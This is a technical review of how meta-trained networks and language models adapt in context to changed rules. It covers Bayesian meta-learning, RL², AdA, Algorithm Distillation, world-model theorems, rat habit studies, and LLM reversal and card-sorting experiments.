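*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training leads such a network towards Bayes' rule even though nobody programs it in. In the two-option game, consider all the training lifetimes in which the network has seen the same history, ending in two losses on the left. Left is still the better option in about 49 per cent of them, and right is better in the other 51 per cent. The network's input is the same in all these lifetimes, so its response must be the same too. Choosing right earns the most on average, and it is also the choice that the Bayesian calculation gives.

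In general, for a system that sees only the history, the training data follow the Bayesian prediction

P(next | history) = Σ_M P(M | history) × P(next | M, history)

which averages over the possible tasks M and weights each by its probability given the history. Training on such data does the work of inference in advance, which Ortega and colleagues call amortising it.

The memory then only needs to hold a summary of the past sufficient for the next decision. In the two-option game, that summary is a single number, the belief in left. For a coin with an unknown bias, it is the counts of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict coin tosses and found that its internal states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

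They assume that the network can represent the best rule, that training finds it, and that the test task belongs to the training family. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked the argument's conclusion on 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks and four were choices between two options. After training, the networks' predictions were nearly identical to the optimal ones, and in the choice tasks the networks earned almost as much reward as the optimal solutions.

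Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of the Bayesian agent. They could translate the networks' states into the agent's with little error, and the translated states produced nearly the right outputs. The reverse translation sometimes failed, probably because the networks kept details that the agent discards, such as the order of heads and tails. Similar states alone would have been weak evidence, because in the choice tasks even untrained networks had states that were easy to translate. Each task lasted 20 steps, and its probabilities stayed fixed throughout. They caution that in more complex tasks, training may not reach the optimal rule.

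### Three routes to a learner

Training a network on reward across tasks was the first of three influential ways to make it learn in context. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the development of this approach from RL² to the Adaptive Agent (AdA). Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) presented AdA as meta-RL on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

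AdA acts in simulated three-dimensional worlds, which it sees through a first-person camera. The goal of each task is a condition on the state of the world, and the agent receives reward only when that condition holds. Each task also has its own rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube may turn into other objects when they come close. Some of these rules are hidden, so the agent must discover them by trying things out. The system can generate more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks. AdA uses a transformer that keeps its memory from one attempt at a task to the next, and an automatic curriculum selects training tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

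Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks whose combinations of goal and rules were not in the training pool. They scored it against a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks. AdA scored above 0.8 on 40 per cent of the tasks on its first attempt, and on 72 per cent with 13 attempts, although its training lifetimes had contained at most six attempts. In one task, it tried different pairs of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end, until it found the pair that worked. It then repeated the solution more efficiently.

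The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 tasks designed by hand. Both improved over repeated attempts. When the researchers rescaled each group's scores to run from its own worst to its own best, AdA improved at least as quickly as the people did. The rescaled scores compare speed of improvement, not skill. Each task's rules stayed the same across attempts, so the comparison tests learning new rules rather than giving up old ones.

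Algorithm Distillation took a different route, by imitating the process of learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its early fumbling to its final success. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

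L(θ) = − Σ log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

where o_t is the current observation, h_{t−1} is the earlier history, and the sum covers all the saved histories. The actions improve over the course of each history, so a transformer that predicts them accurately must produce actions slightly better than those in its context. When it acts in a new task, its own actions and rewards fill the context, and its performance rises.

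Two comparisons support this account. A transformer trained only on the actions of already-expert agents mostly failed to learn in new tasks. Learning also came close to its best level only when the context could hold two to four episodes, long enough to show improvement. In one set of tasks, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements, yet the agent performed close to the best possible level on mostly unseen ones.

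In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the optimal action in a given state from a set of recorded interactions with the task. These records did not have to be learning histories. The trained model explored when it could gather its own data and acted cautiously when it had only a fixed record, although they had not explicitly trained it to do either. They also proved that it can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its training data.

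| | What training optimises | What the experimenter must supply |
|---|---|---|
| RL² and AdA | Reward collected over a lifetime | A family of tasks with a reward in each |
| Algorithm Distillation | Accuracy in predicting a learner's next action | Histories of a learner improving at many tasks |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Accuracy in predicting the optimal action | Records from many tasks, with optimal actions as answers |

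These targets can lead to different behaviour on the same evidence. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to predict an expert's actions can learn to choose each action with the probability that it is correct, a strategy called Thompson sampling. In the two-option game, such a network would choose the right-hand option 21 per cent of the time after one loss on the left, when left is still the better choice. Its chance of a payout on that step would be about 0.60, compared with 0.68 for a network that always chose the option more likely to be correct. After two losses, it would still choose left about half the time. An experimenter who expected a complete switch might mistake those choices for persistence in the old strategy.

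Later work built on all three routes. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) put supervised training of this kind in a single mathematical framework, with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as a special case. Other groups trained in-context learners for robot-like movement and for tasks with much longer histories. Much of the theory since then concerns what the transformer computes.

Language models acquire in-context learning without anyone designing a family of tasks to teach it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it comes from the structure of ordinary text, where even working out what a pronoun refers to requires a simple form of in-context learning. Ortega and colleagues show how such learning can arise unplanned from one long stream of data. A system with limited memory keeps returning to the same internal state, and each stretch of data between returns can act as a separate training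 task. They add that what the system learns to learn in this way is hard to control, which they regard as an open problem for AI safety.

### What the network computes

Recent theory asks whether a transformer could run a known reinforcement learning algorithm on the record in its context, and whether training would lead it to do so. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, give a positive answer for a very simple transformer. One of the algorithms they study is SARSA, which estimates the future reward from each action as a weighted sum of features, with weights w. After n steps it updates them by

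new w = w + (α/n) Σ δ_i φ_i

where φ_i lists the features of the i-th state and action, α sets the size of the update, and δ_i is the gap between the estimate for that action and what the next reward and the next estimate suggest. Liang and Lai write down parameters with which a single transformer layer performs exactly this update. The list w is part of the layer's input, so it can change while the layer's own parameters stay fixed. A surrounding program uses the new w to choose further actions and feeds the results back in.

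They also prove that training converges on such parameters if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. They call this the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. However, the layer uses a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. The layer is also trained to match the correct SARSA update, so the proof does not show that training on reward alone would produce the same algorithm.

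*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer with standard attention in which each layer carries out one step of a method for estimating future reward. Under certain conditions, the error shrinks as the number of layers grows. The paper also proves that the transformer's parameters are among the best possible for a particular training loss, so training could find them without copying an update rule. The result covers only estimating how good a fixed policy is, but an agent that adapts must also choose better actions.

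For changing environments, the closest result comes from Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*. They measure dynamic regret, the difference between the most reward an agent could have earned at each step, given the rewards in force at that moment, and what it did earn. If this total grows in proportion to the number of steps T, the agent never catches up with the changes. They show that a suitably trained transformer can keep it to the order of

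min{ √(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T }

where J is one more than the number of changes and Δ is their total size. With three changes in 10,000 steps, √(JT) is 200, so leaving constants and logarithms aside, the average loss is about 0.02 per step.

The bound requires enough training data and an algorithm for the transformer to imitate that already handles change. Chen and colleagues describe how the transformer's parts can discard outdated information and start learning again, which is necessary in the examples of the read-only directory and the swapped options. But their measure of change counts only changes in reward, so it covers options that swap payouts but does not separately count a change in what a command does.

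These constructions establish what a transformer could compute, while *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) examined the computations of a trained one. Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer model on small grids and branching mazes, using the training method of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. In each new environment, the model received a record of another agent's exploration and had to find the reward from a given starting point.

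The network performed almost as well as possible on the grids once its record contained one encounter with the reward. When the record showed only a roundabout path, the network took a shortcut in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random choices. All the grids had the same layout, so the network could have learned their geometry during training, though the appearance of each square was new.

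Researchers usually divide reinforcement learning methods into model-free methods, which store estimates of how good each action is, and model-based methods, which predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. Wang and colleagues had found behaviour that looked model-based in a two-stage choice task, though it can be interpreted in other ways. Fang and Rajan examined the internal workings of their own model and found that it fitted neither description. As it processed the record, it stored intermediate results alongside the memories of individual steps, then retrieved those results when choosing an action. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that a frozen network that adapts is running a textbook algorithm, even if its choices resemble that algorithm's.

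### Changes that training did not cover

The Bayesian account predicts good adaptation only to changes that the family of training tasks allowed for. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to design training tasks so that a network also copes with other changes. A network trained on the wrong family can be confident when it shouldn't be. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew how uncertain they were. Nothing in its training leads it to be especially cautious in unfamiliar situations. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to such gaps in their knowledge.

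In experiments, networks have transferred what they learned to some new tasks but not others. Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of options with linked payout probabilities, p and 1 − p. These networks did worse when the probabilities were independent, because they could no longer infer one option's probability from the other's. However, networks trained on pairs with a large difference in payout probability also did well on pairs with a small difference.

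Laskin and colleagues tested a more severe mismatch between training and test tasks. Each task had ten options, and the reward was usually under an odd-numbered option in training and an even-numbered one at test. Algorithm Distillation learned the reversed tasks nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, while RL² did markedly worse. This is probably because RL² is trained to maximise reward on the training tasks, which favours neglecting options that are rarely rewarded there, whereas the imitated algorithm tries every option in both kinds of task. Training that fits a network less closely to reward can therefore help it adapt better to an unexpected change.

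Networks can also do worse when sequences are longer than those in training. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) tested several kinds of network on sequences from changing sources and found that this happened to all of them. Some other networks have coped with longer runs. In the examples Mikulik and colleagues give, their small networks still worked when lifetimes were extended from 20 steps to 30, and AdA kept improving beyond its usual number of attempts. Still, if an experimenter changes the rules late in a long run, a network may fail because the record is long rather than because the rules changed.

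None of these results shows in general how far in-context adaptation extends beyond training. AdA's test tasks were new, but they came from the same generator as its training tasks, so its performance on them shows that it can handle new combinations of familiar kinds of rule.

### Whose goal the adaptation serves

Once the weights of an RL² network are fixed, reward affects its behaviour only as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input, performance fell to chance.

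Suppose an experimenter gave the frozen network false reports in the two-option game, showing a payout of 1 whenever the machine paid nothing and 0 whenever it paid. A network that followed the Bayesian rule would settle on the option with the most reported payouts, which is the one that actually pays least, so its adaptation would serve the reward reported in its context. The reported and real rewards were always the same during training, so training did not favour pursuing one over the other.

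The reward used in training still matters because it determined what the network does with its evidence. A network trained to collect payouts and one trained to avoid them could compute the same belief about which option pays more, but they would choose opposite options. The same belief updating serves both goals, so evidence that a network tracks a change well does not by itself identify its goal.

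Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer train networks to predict actions, with no reward in the training loss, although a reward shaped the learner they imitate or defined which actions count as optimal. The trained networks still collect more reward as their context fills. Their behaviour responds to the rewards in context, but it is disputed whether this kind of imitation can amount to learning for the sake of a goal.

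A network may also be guided by neither kind of reward. If reward during training always came from reaching a certain kind of place, the network may head for such places whether or not they still give reward. In the file-saving run, the agent sees no reward at all, so any outcome that guides its adaptation must come from the instruction or from something it acquired in training.

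## What successful adaptation implies about internal models

A system that keeps reaching an outcome while the rules change seems to need some knowledge of how its actions lead to that outcome. Several theorems make this idea precise in terms of world models, meaning internal information from which one could predict the consequences of actions. This information may be spread across a network's weights and need not resemble a map or a simulation.

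### Low regret across many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study an agent that makes a decision to maximise a utility U. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

For example, a mouse that always goes right has no regret on the original ice. On the reversed ice, it gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time but could get it 70 per cent of the time, so its regret is 0.40.

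Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of changes, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. The model is exact if the agent is optimal, but when the agent has small regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit the weakest influences.

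The theorem has five main conditions:

1. The agent copes with every "local intervention" on the environment's variables and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or swapping 0 and 1.
2. No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
3. The agent's decision does not alter any other part of the environment that affects the utility.
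4. Whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function.
5. The agent knows which change has occurred.

The last condition corresponds to the disclosed variant of a test. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment to learn its effects. They point out that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so an agent that adapts to unknown changes needs at least the knowledge required to adapt to known ones.

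The theorem also has rare exceptions. If a variable affects only the spread of the payoffs and never their average, changing it never changes the best decision, so the agent's choices provide no information about it.

### Recovering a probability from a change of mind

In the proof, an investigator queries the agent by naming a change and seeing what the agent decides. The following example of a lamp and a switch uses numbers from a small case in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. The agent earns 1 for correctly stating whether the lamp is on or off, and 0 otherwise. The investigator wants to know how often the lamp is off when the switch is down. The answer is 70 per cent, but the investigator can see only the agent's decisions.

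1. The investigator sets the switch down, and the agent answers "off".
2. The investigator forces the lamp on, and the agent answers "on".
3. The investigator mixes the two changes, setting the switch down with probability q and forcing the lamp on otherwise. If x is the unknown probability, "off" is now correct with probability xq and "on" with probability 1 − xq.
4. The investigator varies q and finds that the agent changes its answer at q = 5/7. An optimal agent changes its answer where both are equally good, so xq = 1 − xq and x = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

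The investigator then repeats the procedure with the switch up. In the example, the lamp is now off only 10 per cent of the time, so the switch must influence the lamp. The general proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back along each causal chain.

The third condition rules out most tests of the kind described so far, because a command-line agent changes the computer it works on. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. However, the algorithm in their earlier workshop paper requires the investigator to know the probabilities for the variables that the decision directly affects, and in the file-saving task the effect of the write command changes.

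### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Each goal is a sequence of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Here δ is a relative failure rate, so the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

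Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.20 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. An agent that achieves longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model, even if it often fails.

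The proof again depends on finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose the agent must try an action 20 times, and each try succeeds with probability 0.75. It can aim for at most r successes or for more than r, and its first move shows which it has chosen. When r is 14, the better choice is "more than 14", which has a probability of 0.62, and when r is 15, it is "at most 15", which has a probability of 0.59. An optimal agent therefore switches between r = 14 and r = 15, and the investigator estimates the success probability as 15/20 = 0.75.

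Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. To reach a target in one move, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not the probability that it will. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal one-step agent's policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. A test that an agent can pass with a single well-chosen command may therefore reveal little about whether it has a world model.

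They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the recovered model still had a low average error. That error fell as the agent became able to achieve longer goals. Good average performance can therefore be enough to recover a fairly accurate model, at least in simple environments.

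*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models often do, and to agents that do not see the whole state. This version requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would already succeed half as often as the best agent. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) reaches a similar result for partly hidden environments that an investigator can repeatedly reset.

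Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with the earlier one and conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a room's temperature and a thermometer reading always change together. An agent that can predict both can plan for any goal in that room without knowing which causes the other. But if somebody then heats the thermometer by hand, the agent needs to know that this will not warm the room.

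### When the agent is not told which environment it is in

An agent facing a hidden change has to work out the rules from its own experience. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what such an agent's memory must contain. Their agent knows its goal but not which of several environments it is in. It turns its history into a memory, and its next action depends only on that memory and the goal.

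They consider two environments that share a state, such as a fork in a path, where the right actions in one environment are wrong in the other. Four quantities matter:

- ρ is the minimum probability that a near-optimal policy reaches the shared state at the relevant step.
- T is the latest step at which this happens.
- γ is the discount factor.
- The value gap is the least that an agent loses by taking a wrong action there instead of a right one.

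The theorem covers an agent whose expected total reward, in both environments, falls short of the best possible by less than

½ × ρ × γ^T × value gap

The agent's memory at the shared state must then have a different probability distribution in each environment. With ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.95, T = 5 and a value gap of 0.2, this threshold is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.774 × 0.2, or about 0.07.

Suppose the agent's shortfall is 0.02 in both environments. Each wrong action at the fork adds at least 0.2 to the shortfall, before multiplying by the discount factor of 0.774. The agent reaches the fork at least 90 per cent of the time, so it acts wrongly there with probability at most 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.774 × 0.2), or about 0.144. If going up is right in the first environment and wrong in the second, the agent goes up at least 85.6 per cent of the time in the first and at most 14.4 per cent in the second. Its action depends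 only on its memory and the goal. The goal is the same in both environments, so the agent's memories must differ between them by at least as much as its actions do.

Yamin and colleagues measure this difference by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Here the total variation must be at least 1 − 2 × 0.144, or about 0.71. If the two environments were equally common, an observer who knew both distributions could identify the environment from the agent's memory at least 85.6 per cent of the time.

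The conclusion holds only if the two environments require different actions. If one action is good enough in both, the agent does not need to tell them apart, so its success after the change does not show that it detected the change.

### The fork in a grid world

Yamin and colleagues tested the theorem in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm, and the agent knows which. In half the episodes, the up and down commands are swapped without the agent being told. They trained each type of agent for 5,000 episodes, with eight separate runs per type, then trained a simple classifier to guess the environment from the agent's internal state at the fork.

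| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy, first visit | Classifier accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Sees its last three positions and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told the environment | 1.00 | | |
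| Recurrent network, told the environment | 0.78 | | |

An agent that simply picked an arm would succeed half the time. The memoryless agent did worse because it often paused at the fork or went back into the corridor until time ran out. The recurrent network that was given the environment's identity succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, so training difficulties, as well as the hidden environment, probably contributed to the other recurrent agents' failures.

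The classifier could not identify the environment on the first visit because nothing in the corridor depends on which commands are swapped. This also shows a limit of the theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy for each environment. That policy would turn the right way at once. An agent whose memory is the same in both environments cannot come within the threshold of both policies. Even if it explores as efficiently as possible, it may fall outside the theorem because it uses up moves finding out which way the commands work. The file-saving agent is in a similar position before its first error message, when its context is the same whether or not the directory is read-only.

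A language model's transcript counts as memory too. Once an error message appears there, the memory differs from what it would have been in the original environment, even if the model ignores the message. A difference in memory is therefore necessary for success but not sufficient, because the model also has to act on it.

Telling two environments apart takes only one bit of information, which is much less than a world model. Yamin and colleagues' second theorem shows that memory contains more if it is enough to estimate how well each action would serve a range of extra one-step goals, such as being in a particular square next. A decoder can then approximately recover the effects of each action from the memory alone. The researchers trained decoders on ForkWorld. For the recurrent agent that saw only positions, the decoder mispredicted 17 per cent of moves at the fork, while always guessing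 the most common result mispredicted 46 per cent. For the memoryless agent, the decoder did no better than this guess.

### What a test can borrow from the theorems

An adaptation test samples only a few changes, while Richens and Everitt's theorem covers every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that adapts to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than a full model. Yamin and colleagues' first theorem needs only two environments, so it most closely matches a test with one original task and one changed task. But its conclusion is weaker, since it shows only that the agent's memory distinguishes the two environments.

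A high success rate does not guarantee low regret. An agent may save the file in 95 per cent of runs after a change but waste dozens of commands each time. Whether that counts as near-optimal depends on how heavily the experimenter penalises the wasted commands.

The recovered model may also be out of date. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, their queries recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. Just after an unannounced change, the agent may still be acting on the old rules, so an investigator who queried the file-saving agent then could recover a model in which /workspace still accepts new files.

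Finally, the theorems assume that the goal is known. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from a policy and a world model, though with limits of its own. Their method derives the world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so observing a policy alone does not reveal both the system's world model and its goal.

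### Why a world model is not yet a goal

A weather forecasting program can model the atmosphere without doing anything to change the weather. Richens and Everitt's theorem also covers prediction tasks. If a system that classifies patients by risk stays accurate under enough known changes, it must have learned how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another, but that doesn't imply that it acts to make anyone healthier. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to avoid the dangers of agents by building "passive oracles", which would essentially be world models.

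Cifuentes's analysis of the proof shows that in the partly hidden environments, an agent can do as well as possible on the proof's goals by moving at random after its first action. It only has to judge which of two events is more likely. A forecaster could do that, so success on such goals is better evidence of knowledge than of a lasting tendency to pursue an outcome.

A world model can also serve many different goals. As a converse to their main result, Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility that depends on the same variables. The same model can therefore lead to opposite choices, just as the same belief does in a network that collects payouts and one that avoids them.

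The theorems still strengthen the case for goals, because a system can select actions for their outcomes only if it has some information about which actions lead to which outcomes. Successful adaptation across a wide enough range of changes shows that the system has this information. This also limits pattern completion as a rival explanation, because a set of stock replies that suited every change the theorem covers would together contain a causal model of the environment. A sceptic could still doubt that the system chooses its replies for the sake of the outcome, but not that it has information about what its actions do. If the test included only a few familiar changes, the sceptic could doubt both.

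## Tests in which the rewarded choice is switched

A rat may press a lever because it expects pressing to bring food, which psychologists call goal-directed action. After enough practice, the sight of the lever may trigger pressing regardless of what the rat expects, which they call a habit. The two look alike as long as nothing changes, so experimenters tell them apart by changing either the value of the food or the effect of the lever.

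### Spoiled food and free water

Outcome devaluation changes the value of the reward. In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson let rats earn one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, so that it came to dislike that kind. When they gave the rats the lever again, pressing it produced no pellets. Rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed less than rats that disliked the free ones.

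Psychologists call a test without rewards an extinction test. If the rats had received pellets during the test, they could have learned from the test itself that pressing led to pellets they disliked. In extinction, they can adjust only by combining what they know about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. Feeding rats a food until they are full also lowers its value. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports that rats fed this way pressed the lever for that food less than a lever for another food.

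Rats that press a lever out of habit keep pressing after they develop an aversion to the reward, but they can press less once pressing produces it again. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, experimenters trained rats for a long time and then paired their reward with illness. In extinction, when pressing produced no reward, these rats pressed about as much as rats whose reward had not been paired with illness. *Stimulus control of habits* reports the same result in rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets. When pressing produced pellets again, those rats pressed less than rats without the aversion.

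Contingency degradation leaves the value of the reward alone and changes what the action does. Lynn Hammond published the classic experiment in 1980, with thirsty rats that pressed a lever for water. Hammond divided time into seconds and gave a small chance of water after each second in which a rat had pressed. Later, the same chance applied to seconds without a press. Water still came and the rats still wanted it, but pressing no longer made it more likely, and they pressed much less. Psychologists express the contingency as

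ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

If both probabilities are 0.05, ΔP is zero, and a rat that presses for the sake of water has no reason to continue.

A change in an environment's dynamics resembles contingency degradation, because the outcome keeps its value while the action loses its effect. Devaluation is closer to a change of goal. But degradation only removes the reason for the original action, and a test of adaptation also needs another action that works. Reversal learning provides one, because the subject first learns which of two options is rewarded more, and the experimenter then swaps their rewards without warning.

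Language models in reversal tasks nearly always keep receiving feedback after the reversal, like the rats that received pellets again. A learner that only strengthens or weakens its choices after each result will eventually switch under these conditions. How soon the model switches, and whether it also changes choices on which it has had no new feedback, are therefore more informative than whether it eventually switches.

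### Rock-paper-scissors with a hint

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, gave language models a reversal task in which they chose between two rock-paper-scissors opponents, Sam and Alex. For 40 games, playing against the better choice, say Sam, gave a 70 per cent chance of winning, 15 per cent of tying and 15 per cent of losing. The odds reversed for the next 40 games, so Alex became the better choice.

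In half the conditions, the prompt included a rule about the first opponent's skill, such as "Sam is not very good at this game". Prompts with and without the rule were each tested with extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, switched on and off. The models were GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash.

With the rule, all four models became less sensitive to the reversal. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost completely rigid, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more to the new odds. Extended reasoning had limited effects that varied by model.

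Habit probably doesn't explain the extra persistence. The models played under the same odds with and without the rule, so any habit formed through practice should have been about equally strong in both cases. The sentence in the prompt caused the difference, but it could have worked either as evidence or as an instruction.

Suppose a model treats the rule as ordinary evidence and is 99 per cent sure that it is true, and that the worse opponent's win and loss rates are the better one's swapped, with 15 per cent wins and 70 per cent losses. Each win against Sam then multiplies the odds that Sam is the better choice by 70/15, or about 4.7, and each loss divides them by the same number. Odds of 99 to 1 are equivalent to the evidence from about three wins. After the reversal, losses to Sam outnumber wins by 0.55 a game on average, so the rule should delay a switch by five or six games, which is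 far too few to explain near-complete rigidity over 40 games.

The rule could influence the model more if the model takes it to describe a lasting trait. Someone who is bad at a game today will probably still be bad at it in half an hour, so the rule may lower the model's estimate of the chance that the odds will change. As in the two-option game described earlier, a learner that rules out change is slow to switch even without a hint. If it plays Sam throughout the first block, it can expect 28 wins and 6 losses, and it would need nearly the whole second block to offset that record.

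The model may also keep choosing Sam out of obedience. The sentence doesn't tell it to, but the model may read it as a hint about what the user wants. An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking the model after each block which opponent is easier to beat. If it named Alex but kept playing Sam, it would not be persisting because it had failed to notice the change. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* used a similar check with people, who judged after each two-minute block how pressing a key related to a money reward, and found that the behaviour of people with the disorder can differ from what they know.

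Instructions make people less flexible too. Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz (2026), in *Rule-based insensitivity to contingencies according to self-reported generalized pliance/tracking*, had 90 people match items to samples. Those told how to respond correctly adapted less when the contingencies changed. About a third of those given only general instructions believed they also had criteria for responding, and this third behaved much like the instructed group. A model may likewise follow a rule it made up, even if its prompt doesn't contain one.

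### Card sorting

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, a person matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols. The tester tells the person only whether each match was right, not which attribute to use. After a run of correct matches, the tester changes the rule without notice.

Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, gave an early group of models 25 text cards at a time and changed the matching rule after six correct matches. GPT-4 matched 82 per cent correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 28.5 per cent, although it scored at least 98 per cent when a single rule applied throughout. Kennedy and Nowak concluded that Gemini could apply each rule but not switch between them.

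Gemini's low score could reflect extreme persistence, guessing or some mixture of the two, because both produce nearly the same score. A player who finds the first rule at once and never abandons it gets six cards out of 25 right, or 24 per cent, while choosing at random among four cards gets 25 per cent on average. Psychologists distinguish the two by counting perseverative errors, in which a player applies the old rule after it has changed, separately from other errors.

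*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported both kinds. The study compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds, changing the rule after eight correct matches in a row. Both were told that the rule could change but not when. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. Gemini was among the best this time. Li and colleagues listed the past choices and results in each prompt and may have used a later version of the model, so its earlier failure is weak evidence of a general inability to switch.

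People made more non-perseverative errors than perseverative ones, while every model except DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite. This does not necessarily mean the models were rigid. Even a perfect player would follow the old rule on the first match after a hidden change, because nothing has yet shown that the rule is out of date. It would then try one of the two remaining attributes and be wrong half the time. Over 64 rounds, that comes to about six perseverative errors and four others, counting the search for the first rule. A player close to perfect will therefore make mostly perseverative errors, and people can have a lower proportion because they make more random mistakes. The number of perseverative errors per rule change is a better measure of rigidity than their share of all errors.

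### Two options with changing odds

When one option is always rewarded and the other never is, a single unrewarded choice is enough to show that the two have been switched. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) tested 32 people and three macaques on a task of this kind. People changed their choice after 96 per cent of unrewarded choices and usually adapted to a reversal after a single error. The macaques changed theirs after 71 per cent and took several trials to adapt.

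When rewards depend on chance, a loss may be bad luck, so the Bayesian rule described earlier often repeats a choice after one loss. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose 100 times between two planets that might hold gold. In one condition, each planet had gold 25 per cent of the time, so staying with one planet did not lower the expected reward. With the least random sampling settings, the models chose the same planet at least 80 times in between 90 and 97 per cent of runs, and they hardly ever switched after a loss.

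The researchers call this stubbornness, but any sequence of choices between equal options earns the same on average. When one planet paid 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, the models chose the better one on 95 to 98 per cent of trials under those settings. That is close to the best strategy as long as the odds stay fixed. The models showed a strong tendency to repeat choices, but testing whether that tendency overrides the pursuit of gold requires reversing the odds.

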